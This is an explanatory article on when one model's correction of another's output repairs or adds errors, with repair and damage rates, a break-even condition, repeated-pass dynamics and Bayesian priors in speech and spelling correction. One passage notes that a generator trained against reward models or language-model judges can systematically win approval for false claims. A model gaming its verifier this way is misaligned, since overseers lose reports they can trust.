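# When using one model to correct another reduces or compounds error

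## What it means for one model to correct another

Many AI systems pass one model's output to a second model, or back to the same model, for rewriting, criticism or checking. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from medical dictation. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce language) that also accepts audio, correctly transcribed the phrase "loss of hair" from an English recording. When the same model was given its transcript without the recording and told to correct likely recognition mistakes, it changed the phrase to "loss of hearing".

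Both phrases are ordinary English for a complaint that a patient might bring to a doctor, so the model could not tell from the text alone which one the speaker had used. It had instructions to leave a fragment unchanged if it was unsure, but it made the change anyway. The edited version reads as smoothly as the original, so a clinician who saw only that version would have no reason to doubt it. When the model had the recording, it kept "loss of hair". Correction steps fix real mistakes but also spoil some correct output, and whether a given step is worth having depends on the balance between the two.

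### Rewriting, criticism and verification

The *generator* is the model or speech recogniser that produces the first output. The step after it takes one of three forms, which differ in their inputs and outputs.

In rewriting, a model called a *corrector* takes an output and returns a complete new version, which may be identical to the old one. The transcript editor that produced "loss of hearing" is a corrector, and so is a chatbot asked to improve its own answer to an arithmetic problem. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research up to May 2024, calls this direct refinement because no written feedback comes between the first version and the second.

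Criticism adds that feedback. A *critic* receives the output, usually with the original task, and writes comments on it, for instance that the third line of a calculation drops a minus sign. A separate model call then takes the task, the output and the comments and returns a revised version. A single model can produce the output, criticise it and revise it, given different instructions for each step. This process can introduce new errors, because the critic may object to a correct line or the reviser may mishandle a valid objection.

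A *verifier* receives a task and a candidate answer and returns a verdict, either accept/reject or a score, without rewriting the answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) had each verifier reason in writing about the problem and the proposed solution, then finish with the word "correct" or "incorrect". Some verifiers are not language models. For example, a suite of software tests can check a program. Other verifiers are reward models, which return a number where a critic would return text, as *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) notes.

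A verifier's verdict changes the final output only if the system acts on it. The system may discard a rejected answer and generate another until one passes (rejection sampling), or generate many answers and keep the one with the highest score. A verifier can therefore also make the output worse by causing the system to discard correct answers.

Working systems often combine the forms. Aletheia, a mathematics research agent that Google DeepMind (2026) built on its Gemini Deep Think model, has a generator that proposes a solution and a verifier that looks for flaws in it. A solution that the verifier finds correct becomes the final output, and one that needs only minor fixes goes to a separate reviser. The agent can also report that it failed to solve the problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) likens a similar system, Rethlas, to a mathematician working with a referee.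 The same notes describe OSVerify, in which one agent identifies possible errors in a proof and another checks whether they are real.

*Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes review by a language model from formal proof checking. A formal checker applies fixed rules of logic to every step. A language model reviews the argument much as a human referee would, and either can pass a false step that reads well.

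### Which model checks, and what it can see

The second model may be the same as the first, related to it, or unrelated. Lu and colleagues distinguish these cases by model family. In their work, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size) may check its own solutions, those of a smaller Llama 3, or those of a model from the separate Qwen family. Family matters because related models tend to share mistakes. The second model also does not have to be stronger than the first. In much of the work Kamoi and colleagues surveyed, a small model with special training corrected a large commercial one.

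The second model may have only the task and the first output, or it may have *external feedback*, which is information that the generator did not have, such as the result of running a program or a document from a web search. An unrelated model given only the text may have no more information about the case than the first model did, while the same model has more if it is given the result of a failed software test. In the "loss of hair" case, the second pass had less information than the first because it had only the words and not the recording.

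A corrector relies on expectation when information about the case runs out. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through the typing error "acress". In its collection of about 404 million words, "across" occurs 120,844 times and "actress" 9,321 times. A program that knows only these counts should expect "across" about 13 times as often as "actress" before it looks at the error. That expectation is its *prior*. *Evidence* is information about the particular case, here the letters on the page. Typists are more likely to leave the "t" out of "ct" than to type "e" for "o", so the letters are evidence for "actress", which is what the writer meant.

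A recording gives much more evidence of what a speaker said than any transcript of it. Kudryavtsev and colleagues describe another clip in which the speaker said "seizure" and a conventional recogniser wrote "see you soon". Gemini left the phrase unchanged when it worked without the recording and was told not to add or delete words, but it wrote "seizure" when it had the recording.

Good evidence does not help if the checker fails to use it. A *blind spot* is a kind of error that a corrector or verifier almost never catches. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gives an example using the sum 1 + 1. The model ended its turn without comment when Tsui placed the false answer 3 in its own reply, but corrected it to 2 when the same answer appeared in the user's message. So the model could do the arithmetic but did not apply it to text presented as its own. (Tsui uses "blind spot" more narrowly,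 for the relative loss of accuracy when an error is in the model's reply rather than the user's message.) A second checker with the same blind spot would add little.

### Counting errors in a transcript

The usual measure for transcripts is the *word error rate*, or WER. To compute it, one lines up the transcript with a reference, meaning a trusted record of what the speaker said, and counts the words that the transcript has substituted, deleted and inserted:

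WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

If the ten-word reference is "the patient reports loss of hair and a dry cough" and the transcript reads "the patient reports loss of hearing and dry cough today", the transcript replaces "hair" with "hearing", omits "a" and adds "today". Three errors against ten reference words give a WER of 30%. A recogniser that adds enough words can score above 100%, because insertions count as errors but do not lengthen the reference.

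Word error rate (WER) counts every word equally. Suppose a first transcript of the same sentence only drops the "a", for a WER of 10%. A corrector restores the "a" but changes "hair" to "hearing". The WER is still 10%, so comparing the two scores would make it seem that the corrector had done nothing, even though it fixed a trivial error and introduced one that changes the patient's symptom. Detecting this requires counting repairs and new errors separately.

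### Why people add a second step

One model can correct another mainly because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note that a model may answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" more accurately than "What is the capital of France?", just as a person may recognise a name in a list without being able to recall it. They distinguish this factual gap from computational and aesthetic gaps. For example, a completed Sudoku takes far less time to check than to solve, and readers can recognise that Shakespeare's prose is good without being able to write it.

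To find out where the factual gap comes from, the researchers trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a disease that does not exist, and tested them throughout training. The models learned to recognise facts before they could recall them. For a while, a model could score near zero at supplying an answer but well above chance at judging one, and the gap generally closed with more training. OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern on real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, and the gap closed sooner for facts with wider coverage. If that is right, checking its own facts helps a model most when it has met a fact often enough to recognise it but not often enough to recall it.

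The advantage also depends on which wrong answers the checker has to reject. "Banana" is easier to rule out as the capital of France than "London", and a competent generator's mistakes will mostly be plausible ones like "London". A checker may also accept outdated answers. When Davidson and colleagues retrained their models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer when asked but still accepted the old one as correct too. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) argues more generally that checking takes little work only after somebody has specified what counts as correct. A model that writes this specification is generating again, and whatever it leaves out affects every later verdict.

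People are also short of time to do the checking themselves. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 software engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. About 45% named code review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code those agents had written. Only 14% said their organisations had clear and consistent standards for reviewing AI-generated code. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, which is some reason for caution about the size of the bottleneck.

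In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) found the same pressure on reviewers in a survey of 2,590 people at one large software company. But using AI review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up with the volume of proposed changes. This result is correlational, and the most overloaded teams may have been the quickest to try AI review. Still, it doesn't support the idea that a model reviewer is enough to relieve human reviewers.

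Training AI systems also relies on model judgments. In Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Kamoi describes human annotation as useful but often too slow and costly to be practical, and developers have turned to models that grade other models or themselves. In some of the methods that *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) covers, a verifier learns to predict whether each step of an answer is right, and its predictions then guide how training changes the generator. A verifier's mistake during this training can affect every answer the generator gives afterwards.

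*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets out three requirements for such a verifier. Its verdicts must track the truth, it must take far less computation to run than the generator, and a generator trained against it must not be able to win approval systematically for false claims. According to the paper, only formally grounded domains have verifiers that meet these requirements, namely proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games. Other domains rely on human raters, reward models and language-model judges, which all fail the third requirement once the generator optimises hard enough against them.

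Correction helps when it makes more wrong outputs right than right outputs wrong, and when that happens is an open question for any particular system. A researcher can check using the right answers in a test set, but a hospital that runs a transcript editor on today's dictation has only the original and edited versions, so somebody has to go back to the recording wherever the two differ.

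## Repairs, damage and the break-even point

A researcher who has the right answers can score every output before and after the corrector handles it. These two scores put each output in one of four cells. The counts below are for an invented test of 2,000 questions.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 1,425 kept | 75 damaged | 1,500 |
| Wrong before | 150 repaired | 350 still wrong | 500 |

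The *baseline accuracy*, p, is the share of outputs that were right before correction, here 1,500 of 2,000, or 0.75. The *repair rate*, r, is the share of initially wrong outputs that the corrector makes right, here 150 of 500, or 0.30. The *damage rate*, d, is the share of initially right outputs that it makes wrong, here 75 of 1,500, or 0.05.

After correction, the right outputs are the ones that survived, p(1 − d), plus the ones the corrector repaired, (1 − p)r. Subtracting the old accuracy, p, leaves the change:

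new accuracy − old accuracy = (1 − p)r − p·d

In the example this is 0.25 × 0.30 − 0.75 × 0.05, or 0.0375, so accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.7875.

The formula only counts outcomes, so it applies however the corrector works. It requires the same items to be scored before and after correction, with the same rule for success. That rule can be a match with a reference answer or, as *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out, passing a set of software tests.

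As with word error rates, r and d cannot be calculated from the two scores alone. A gain of one point on 2,000 questions could come from 20 repairs and no damage, or from 300 repairs and 280 damaged answers. *SIRIS* (2026) reports an example with recent models. Each model decided whether to keep or abandon a recommendation based on a faulty simulator, then reviewed its decision. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, which raised its score by 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for a gain of one point.

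### When a corrector breaks even

Correction raises accuracy when (1 − p)r is greater than p·d. Dividing both sides by (1 − p)d gives the break-even condition:

r/d > p/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs for every incorrect one. It rises steeply as the generator improves, because the corrector has fewer errors to repair and more correct answers to damage.

| Baseline accuracy (p) | p/(1 − p) | Highest damage rate that r = 0.30 can offset |
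|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 10% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 3.3% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 1.6% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.3% |

If the corrector from the example, with r = 0.30 and d = 0.05, processes 2,000 answers from a generator that is right 95% of the time, it repairs 30 of the 100 wrong answers and damages 95 of the 1,900 right ones. Accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.9175, although r and d have not changed. At this baseline, even a corrector that repaired every error would lower accuracy if it damaged more than one in 19 right answers.

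Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, found the same effect in real models. Zhang had 29 models revise their own answers without new information. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes/no questions about short passages, repaired 35.0% of its errors and damaged 5.4% of its right answers. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, answering grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark, also repaired 35.0% of its errors but damaged 19.1% of its right answers. Even so, the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points, while the large model's fell by 1.1, because they started at different levels. The large model was right 89% of the time before revising, so it had few errors to repair and many right answers to damage. It repaired 122 answers and damaged 159. The small model started at 17%, and it repaired 381 answers and damaged 44.

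The small model's gain probably overstates its skill at correction. Its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 71.0% on its first attempt at GSM8K in the earlier *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The small model's starting score of 17% suggests that Zhang's first pass fell well short of what the model could do, and that the second pass recovered some of the difference.

A high baseline score does not by itself determine whether a second pass helps or hurts. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) gave two OpenAI models a second pass at a reasoning test. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.78% to 96.36%. GPT-5.2 had more errors to repair, but its score fell further, from 84.21% to 83.14%.

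When the corrector rewrites only the outputs it flags as wrong, each rate is the share it flags multiplied by the share of those that the rewrite fixes or breaks. If it flags 60% of the wrong outputs and fixes half of those, r is 0.30. If it also flags 10% of the right outputs and breaks half of those, d is 0.05. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) uses this split to explain why better error detection may not raise accuracy. A model that has never learned a fact almost never produces it in a rewrite, even when the error is reliably flagged. Supplying the correct reference value solves this problem. On physical constants, which frontier models nearly always get right, correction slightly lowered accuracy.

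In 2024, Yang and colleagues separately measured how often a model keeps its right answers, which they call the *confidence level* (1 − d), and how often it fixes its wrong ones, which they call the *critique score* (r). They showed that accuracy after correction is the average of these two rates, weighted by p and 1 − p. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo damaged only 3.2% of its right answers, against 8.3% for Llama 3 8B. Even so, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, while Llama's rose from 71.0% to 78.1%.

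Yang and colleagues also tried to improve both the repair rate and the damage rate through instructions, but improving one usually worsened the other. Prompting Llama 3 8B to look for errors raised its repair rate on GSM8K from 44.9% to 47.9%, but raised its damage rate from 8.3% to 22.3%. Prompting it to be confident lowered both rates.

### Repeated passes

Some systems run the corrector several times. Suppose that every pass has the same r and d, whatever happened earlier. Each output then moves between two states, right and wrong, with fixed probabilities. This is a two-state *Markov chain*, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. If accuracy before a pass is A, accuracy after it is

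A(1 − d) + (1 − A)r = r + (1 − r − d)A

Accuracy stops changing when the repairs, (1 − A)r, equal the damage, A·d. Solving for A gives the resting point:

A* = r/(r + d)

With r = 0.30 and d = 0.05, the resting point A* is 0.30/0.35, or 0.857. One pass changes accuracy by (r + d)(A* − A). Since r + d is positive, a pass raises accuracy when A is below A* and lowers it when A is above A*. This is the break-even condition solved for accuracy.

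In the example, each pass leaves accuracy 65% as far from the resting point as it was before. A generator that starts at 0.75 reaches 0.788 after one pass, 0.812 after two and 0.845 after five. One that starts at 0.95 drops to 0.918 after one pass, 0.896 after two and 0.868 after five, which raises its error rate from 5% to 13%.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this recursion and tests it on eight models and eight datasets. The researchers measured the rates in a single round of self-correction and used them to predict accuracy in later rounds. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds. They also varied Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy from 0% to 100% by supplying right or wrong first answers, and accuracy ended at the same value each time. They call this value an upper bound, but that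 is true only when accuracy starts below it. When every first answer was right, accuracy fell to that value.

If d is zero, the resting point moves to 100%. Yang and colleagues produced this case artificially by using the known answers to stop revision as soon as the model was right. Each pass then multiplies the error rate by 1 − r.

Constant rates are a strong assumption. They imply that an answer that is still wrong after four repair attempts is as easy to fix as a new wrong answer, and that a right answer is equally likely to stay right whatever its history. They also ignore any effect of earlier drafts, which is reasonable if the model sees only its latest answer, as in Yang and colleagues' tests, but less so if it sees the whole conversation.

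Repeated correction is likely to fix the easy errors first. Suppose that each pass has a 60% chance of repairing any wrong answer in one half and no chance of repairing those in the other half. The first pass repairs 30% of the wrong answers. Five in seven of those that remain can't be repaired, so the second pass repairs only 17% of them. The damage rate may also fall if the right answers most prone to damage are damaged first. A resting point calculated from the first pass can therefore be too high or too low, depending on whether the repair rate or the damage rate falls faster.

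The evidence is mixed on whether these rates stay constant across rounds. Yang and colleagues found both rates nearly constant for Llama 3 8B, the only model for which they report this check. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models up to three rounds to fix their wrong answers to harder GSM8K problems. GPT-3.5 fixed 68% and Claude 3 Haiku 61%. In a separate single-pass test, they had fixed 27% and 29%. At constant rates, they would have fixed 61% and 64% after three rounds, which is close to the actual results. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three at 94%, fixed 20% of its errors in the first round and then stalled. At a constant rate, it would have fixed 49% after three rounds. DeepSeek had only 30 errors to begin with, so the margin of error is wide, but 49% still lies outside it.

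Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, such as misreading the problem, while weaker ones make more arithmetic errors that a second look will catch. The evidence for this explanation is weak because the models classified their own errors. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* (2026) reports a consistent result from programming. Whether GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a failed program depended overwhelmingly on the task. If models rarely recover on some tasks, those tasks will make up a growing share of what later passes have to work on.

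In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng (2026) independently reached the same two-state model and break-even condition as Reitich. They measured repair and damage rates for seven models on two sets of maths problems and a set of yes/no questions requiring several steps of reasoning. Only models with a damage rate below about 0.5% avoided losing accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini stayed level, while GPT-5 was among those that got worse.

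GPT-4o-mini lost 6.2 points at a damage rate of 2%. One pass at that rate can lower the score by at most two points, so the loss must have built up over several rounds. When Liu and Meng told the model to verify its answer before revising it, the damage rate fell to zero and the loss became a gain of 0.2 points. The gain was small because the new instruction stopped the damage without adding many repairs.

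The 0.5% boundary fits the models and tests that Liu and Meng used, and there is no reason to expect it elsewhere. A model that starts at 95% accuracy and repairs a tenth of its errors breaks even at a damage rate of 0.1/19, or 0.53%. A model with more errors and a better repair rate can still gain accuracy at a much higher damage rate. In Zhang's data, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B damaged 4.2% of its right answers on GSM8K and still gained 6.5 points, because it started at 80% accuracy and repaired 48% of its errors.

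### Reversing the roles of two models

An experiment by Reitich is good evidence that r and d depend on more than the model, and so cannot be looked up before building a system. Llama 3.2 and Mistral each solved the same 500 arithmetic problems alone, then solved them again with the other's worked solution in view. Reitich asked each model only to solve the problem, not to criticise the other's solution. Each model's unaided answer counts as the output before correction.

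| Worked solution from | Final answer from | Repaired | Damaged | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Llama 3.2 | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 0.838 | 0.674 |
| Llama 3.2 | Mistral | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 0.346 | 0.852 |

When shown Mistral's solutions, Llama repaired 40% of its own errors and damaged 27% of its correct answers. When shown Llama's solutions, Mistral repaired 80% and damaged 6%. The difference in baselines explains only part of this contrast. If Llama had repaired and damaged answers at Mistral's rates, it would have gained about eight points from its baseline of 0.838. Instead it lost 16 points, because the solutions it received were often wrong and it often followed them. Reitich found similar damage in program revision, where material from a second model made working programs more likely to break.

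Mistral gained 51 points with Llama's help, reaching 0.852, but Llama alone scored 0.838, which is seven fewer problems out of 500. Using Llama's answers alone would have given nearly all of the benefit.

### Using measured rates on other tasks

Rates measured on a test set are useful mainly if they predict results on new work. Reitich generated three sets of arithmetic problems, each with 100 problems at each of five depths of nested operations. Reitich estimated r and d on two sets, predicted accuracy after correction on the third, and repeated this until each set had served as the test. For Mistral with Llama's solutions, predictions using one pair of rates for all depths were off by 0.8 percentage points on average. Predictions using separate rates for each depth were no more accurate.

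Reitich then recalculated the predictions as though every problem in the test set came from a single depth, keeping the same rates and model outputs. Predictions from the single pair of rates were now off by 7.1 points on average, and those from separate rates by 3.8. For the worst depth in each set, the average errors were 14.1 and 9.9 points. The error on the original mix had been small partly because predictions that were too high at some depths happened to cancel predictions that were too low at others. A team that measures a corrector on routine cases and then uses it on hard ones can't rely on the errors cancelling in the same way.

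Predictions this rough can still support a decision when the effect is large. For Llama with Mistral's solutions, the estimated rates implied a loss at every depth. Skipping the step on the test sets kept accuracy at 0.849, while always applying it would have lowered accuracy to 0.649.

Ordinary tasks have no depth labels, so Reitich looked for a substitute in GSM8K. The operation there was different: a third model, Qwen 2.5, chose between two of Llama's answers. This raised overall accuracy from 0.718 to 0.740. Of six surface features, including length and how many numbers the question contains, the number of sentences separated the problems best. On the 134 problems with six or more sentences, accuracy fell slightly, from 0.537 to 0.515. But Reitich picked this feature after trying all six on the same data, so the pattern may not hold for new problems.

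Chaining two different operations raises a further difficulty. Suppose the first has rates r₁ and d₁ and the second r₂ and d₂. If the second operation's success depends only on whether the answer it receives is right, then an initially wrong answer ends up right with probability

r₁(1 − d₂) + (1 − r₁)r₂

The first term covers answers that the first step repairs and the second step leaves alone, and the second term covers answers that only the second step repairs. Reitich tested this on a chain in which Mistral answered after seeing Llama's solution, and Qwen 2.5 then checked Mistral's answer and replaced it if it seemed wrong. The problems were the same arithmetic sets, with 100 pairs of simultaneous equations added to each set.

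When Reitich used the same set of problems for all the estimates, the combined rates agreed fairly well with the direct start-to-finish measurement, although the largest difference in a probability was 0.13. Predictions for a new set were less reliable. On one held-out set, rates pooled over all the problems overestimated final accuracy by 12 points on the simultaneous equations and by 11 on the deepest arithmetic. Using separate rates for each type of problem cut those errors to 2 and 6 points. A correct answer after the first step doesn't show how hard the problem was, and the answer to a hard problem can still go wrong at the second step.

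## How a corrector should weigh expectation against evidence

When a transcript contains an unlikely word, either the recogniser made a mistake or the speaker said something unusual. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the way to weigh the two possibilities. For two candidate words, A and B, it reads

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The *prior odds* are how many times as likely A is as B before considering the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times as probable the evidence would be if the true word were A as if it were B. Multiplying them gives the *posterior odds*, which are how many times as likely A is as B given the evidence. In the "acress" example, "across" is about 13 times as common as "actress" in the word counts, so "actress" is the more likely word only if a typist who meant it is more than about 13 times as likely to type "acress" as one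 who meant "across".

### Origins in spelling and speech recognition

Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, applied this rule to words that the Unix spelling checker had rejected. They treated typing as a *noisy channel*, in which the typist knows the right word but noise alters it on the way to the keyboard. Their program, CORRECT, listed every word that differed from the typed one by one inserted, deleted or substituted letter, or by two swapped letters. It multiplied each candidate's prior probability, estimated from Associated Press news text, by the probability of the typing slip. For "laywer" it gave "lawyer" 100%, and for "winky" it gave "windy" 69% and "wink" 20%.

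Human judges were very reluctant to choose a correction without context, and much more comfortable once they could see a line or two of the surrounding text. Context also helped the correction program, CORRECT, but only when it was estimated carefully. *A Robust Text Processing Technique Applied to Lexical Error Recovery* reports that CORRECT agreed with the judges in 87% of cases without context, and that one simple way of estimating context from raw counts made it perform worse. Church and Gale concluded that adding sources of knowledge generally improves a program if each source provides new, independent information. A second model that repeats the first one's expectations does not provide such information.

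CORRECT dealt only with strings that were not words. Mays, Damerau and Mercer (1991), whose method *Correcting Real-Word Spelling Errors* (2023) reviews, looked for errors that produce another real word, so any word in a sentence might be wrong. They chose one probability that a typed word is right and divided the remainder equally among similar words. Suppose that probability is 0.99 and every word has ten similar ones. The likelihood ratio then favors the typed word over each similar word by 0.99 to 0.001, or 990 to 1, so a similar word must be 990 times as probable in the sentence to replace it. Lowering the probability to 0.9 cuts the ratio to 90 to 1, and the program will make more changes, both good and bad.

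Speech recognition had taken the same approach earlier. *Design of a linguistic statistical decoder for the recognition of continuous speech* (Jelinek, Bahl and Mercer, 1975) described a decoder that received a string of phonetic symbols from an acoustic processor and searched for the most likely sentence behind it. *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Continuous Speech Recognition*, by the same researchers in 1983, treated speech recognition as a whole as a maximum likelihood problem, using statistical models of how speech is produced. McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020) explain in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion* that such systems had one model for the probability of the sounds given the words and another for the probability of the words. The prior therefore entered the calculation once, through the second model.

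### Counting the same prior twice

Many newer recognisers have no such division. An *end-to-end* recogniser is a single neural network that learns from recordings paired with transcripts and computes the probability of each possible transcript given the recording. It learns to match sounds to words, and it also learns which words and phrases are common in the transcripts. Its scores are posterior probabilities, so they already contain a prior, known as the *internal prior* or internal language model.

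In an invented example with real drug names, a doctor says "Cerebyx", a seizure drug that few doctors dictate. The sounds are 200 times as probable if the doctor said "Cerebyx" as if the doctor said "Celebrex", a common painkiller. The prior favours "Celebrex" by 100 to 1.

| | Odds, Cerebyx to Celebrex | Probability of Cerebyx |
|---|---|---|
| Audio alone | 200 to 1 | 99.5% |
| Audio and prior, counted once | 2 to 1 | 67% |
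| Audio and prior, counted twice | 1 to 50 | 2% |

The recogniser's output, "Cerebyx", corresponds to the second row, where the odds in its favour are 2 to 1, lower than the audio alone would justify. If a corrector with the same prior treats those odds as if they came only from the audio, it multiplies them by 1/100 again. The odds are then 50 to 1 against the rare name, so the corrector replaces it, although the recording has provided no new evidence.

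A corrector that receives only the written word "Cerebyx" doesn't have the 200 to 1 or 2 to 1 ratios. It can still avoid counting the prior twice if it knows how often this recogniser confuses the two names. Suppose the recogniser writes "Cerebyx" for 60% of spoken Cerebyxes and 0.1% of spoken Celebrexes. The written word then has a likelihood ratio of 600 to 1 in favour of "Cerebyx". With a prior of 100 to 1 in favour of "Celebrex", the odds are 6 to 1 that "Cerebyx" is correct. The written word is strong evidence because the recogniser's own prior makes it unlikely to write the rare name. A corrector that assumed a likelihood ratio of only 10 to 1 would calculate odds of 10 to 1 for "Celebrex" and change the word.

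### Subtracting the internal prior

If a system keeps the recogniser's scores, it can divide out the internal prior before multiplying by a new one. Systems usually do this with logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition and division into subtraction. They give each candidate transcript the score

log recogniser score + λ × log language-model score − μ × log internal prior

and choose the candidate with the highest total.

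The first term is the recogniser's probability for the transcript given the recording. The second is the probability that a separate language model gives the same words without the recording, which is the prior the system should have. The third removes the recogniser's own prior. The weights λ and μ set the strength of the second and third terms, and engineers tune them on recordings with known transcripts.

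Zeyer, Merboldt and colleagues (2021) derive the rule from Bayes' theorem in *Librispeech Transducer Model with Internal Language Model Prior Correction*. The recogniser's posterior is proportional to the likelihood of the audio times the internal prior, so dividing by the internal prior recovers the likelihood, up to a factor that is the same for every candidate. Multiplying by the new prior then gives the posterior the system needs.

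In the drug example, suppose a language model trained on a neurology ward's notes favours "Celebrex" by only 20 to 1. With both weights at one, the odds for "Cerebyx" become 2 × 1/20 × 100, or 10 to 1. If the system added the ward's model without subtracting the old prior, the odds would be 2 × 1/20, or 1 to 10. The system would then choose the wrong drug, even though the ward's model favours "Celebrex" less than the old prior does, because the old prior would still be counted.

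A common method called *shallow fusion* leaves out the third term. *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (2025), a survey, describes it as a heuristic that stays biased towards the recogniser's internal prior. Lowering λ reduces the double counting, but it also reduces the benefit of any information the new language model has and the recogniser lacks.

The internal prior is the probability the recogniser assigns to a transcript, averaged over all possible recordings and weighted by how likely each recording is. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so researchers approximate it.

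In their *density ratio* method, McDermott and colleagues trained a separate language model on the recogniser's training transcripts and used its scores as the internal prior. The method assumes that people pronounce the same words in roughly the same way in the old and new settings, so only the choice of words differs. They tested a recogniser trained on 190,000 hours of YouTube audio on spoken searches, with a second language model trained on 21 million search transcripts.

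| Method | WER on spoken searches | Deleted words |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 17.5% | 3.9% |
| Search language model added | 14.5% | 4.6% |
| YouTube prior also subtracted, equal weights | 13.0% | 3.3% |
| YouTube prior also subtracted, separate weights | 12.5% | 3.9% |

Adding the search model without subtraction lowered the overall error rate but made the system drop more words. Every extra word lowers a language model's score for a transcript, so counting two such scores favours short transcripts. The tuned settings are consistent with this explanation, since shallow fusion worked best with a bonus for each word piece the system wrote, while the density ratio method needed a small penalty.

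The tuning also showed that applying Bayes' rule literally would have been a mistake. The derivation gives both language models a weight of one. On the development recordings, with the length setting held fixed, weights of one produced a WER of 16.3%, compared with 13.1% for weights of one half and 18.0% for weights of zero. The formula assumes that all its probabilities are accurate, and smaller weights limit the harm when some are not.

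A second approximation uses the recogniser itself. If engineers replace the network's audio input with zeros, or with an average, it can predict the next word only from the words before it, as a language model does. According to *Internal Language Model Training for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021), this works only if the network roughly adds together the contributions of the audio and the earlier words. Zeyer and colleagues tried it on LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook recordings. On the harder part of the test data (test-other), their recogniser had a WER of 8.60% alone, 6.56% with shallow fusion and 5.74% after they also subtracted the internal prior, which they estimated from averaged audio. They found the results very sensitive to the two weights.

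In *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition*, Tsunoo, Kashiwagi and colleagues (2022) point out that a poor estimate of the recognizer's internal language model gives a faulty correction, and that subtraction complicates the search for the best transcript. They instead trained one model to represent the difference between the external and internal language models, and it did better than subtracting an estimate in most of their tests.

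The density ratio method also takes a lot of computation when one of its language models is large. Recognisers usually build several candidate transcripts in parallel, one piece at a time, and *Merging the Knowledge of LLMs for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) notes that the method has to run both language models at every step. *Delayed Fusion* (2025) adds that the recogniser and the language model may divide words into different pieces, so their scores apply to different pieces of text. Having a language model edit a finished transcript avoids both problems, but the editor then has no recogniser scores.

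Engineers can also connect the language model to the recogniser's audio network, so that one system learns to use both. Schmitt, Zeyer and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs and Speech* that shallow fusion, which keeps the two models' scores separate, consistently beat this integration on speech like the training data. On a more varied set of tests, the integrated model had the lower average word error rate, mostly because it did better on unfamiliar kinds of speech. Shallow fusion is therefore a strong baseline, but not always the best design.

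### What changes when the corrector keeps the recogniser's scores

Koch, Zeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition*, tested the same corrector with and without access to the recogniser's scores. Their corrector is a *denoising language model*, which learns from pairs of faulty and correct transcripts. To make enough pairs, they ran about 800 million words of text through a speech synthesiser and had a recogniser transcribe the result. They also disturbed the process, for example by masking parts of the audio, because the recogniser made too few mistakes on clean synthetic speech. Unlike an ordinary language model, a corrector trained this way can learn the errors a particular recogniser tends to make.

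*Greedy* correction is one of the three methods compared. The corrector receives the recogniser's single best transcript and writes a new version, choosing the most probable next piece of text at each step. That version is final, even if it doesn't match the recording.

*Denoising speech recognition* (DSR) decoding also gives the corrector the single best transcript, but treats the corrector's rewrites as proposals and pools them with the recogniser's leading candidates. It then scores every candidate by adding the recogniser's log score to the corrector's weighted log score and subtracting a weighted internal prior. A fluent rewrite that fits the recording badly gets a low recogniser score and can lose to the original transcript.

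The third method, *DLM-sum*, gives the corrector several of the recogniser's transcripts, typically 20. If the recogniser rates two words about equally likely, the corrector can then use both. For each possible output, DLM-sum averages the corrector's probabilities across the transcripts, weighting each transcript by the recogniser's confidence in it. It then combines this average with the recogniser's score and the internal prior, as DSR does.

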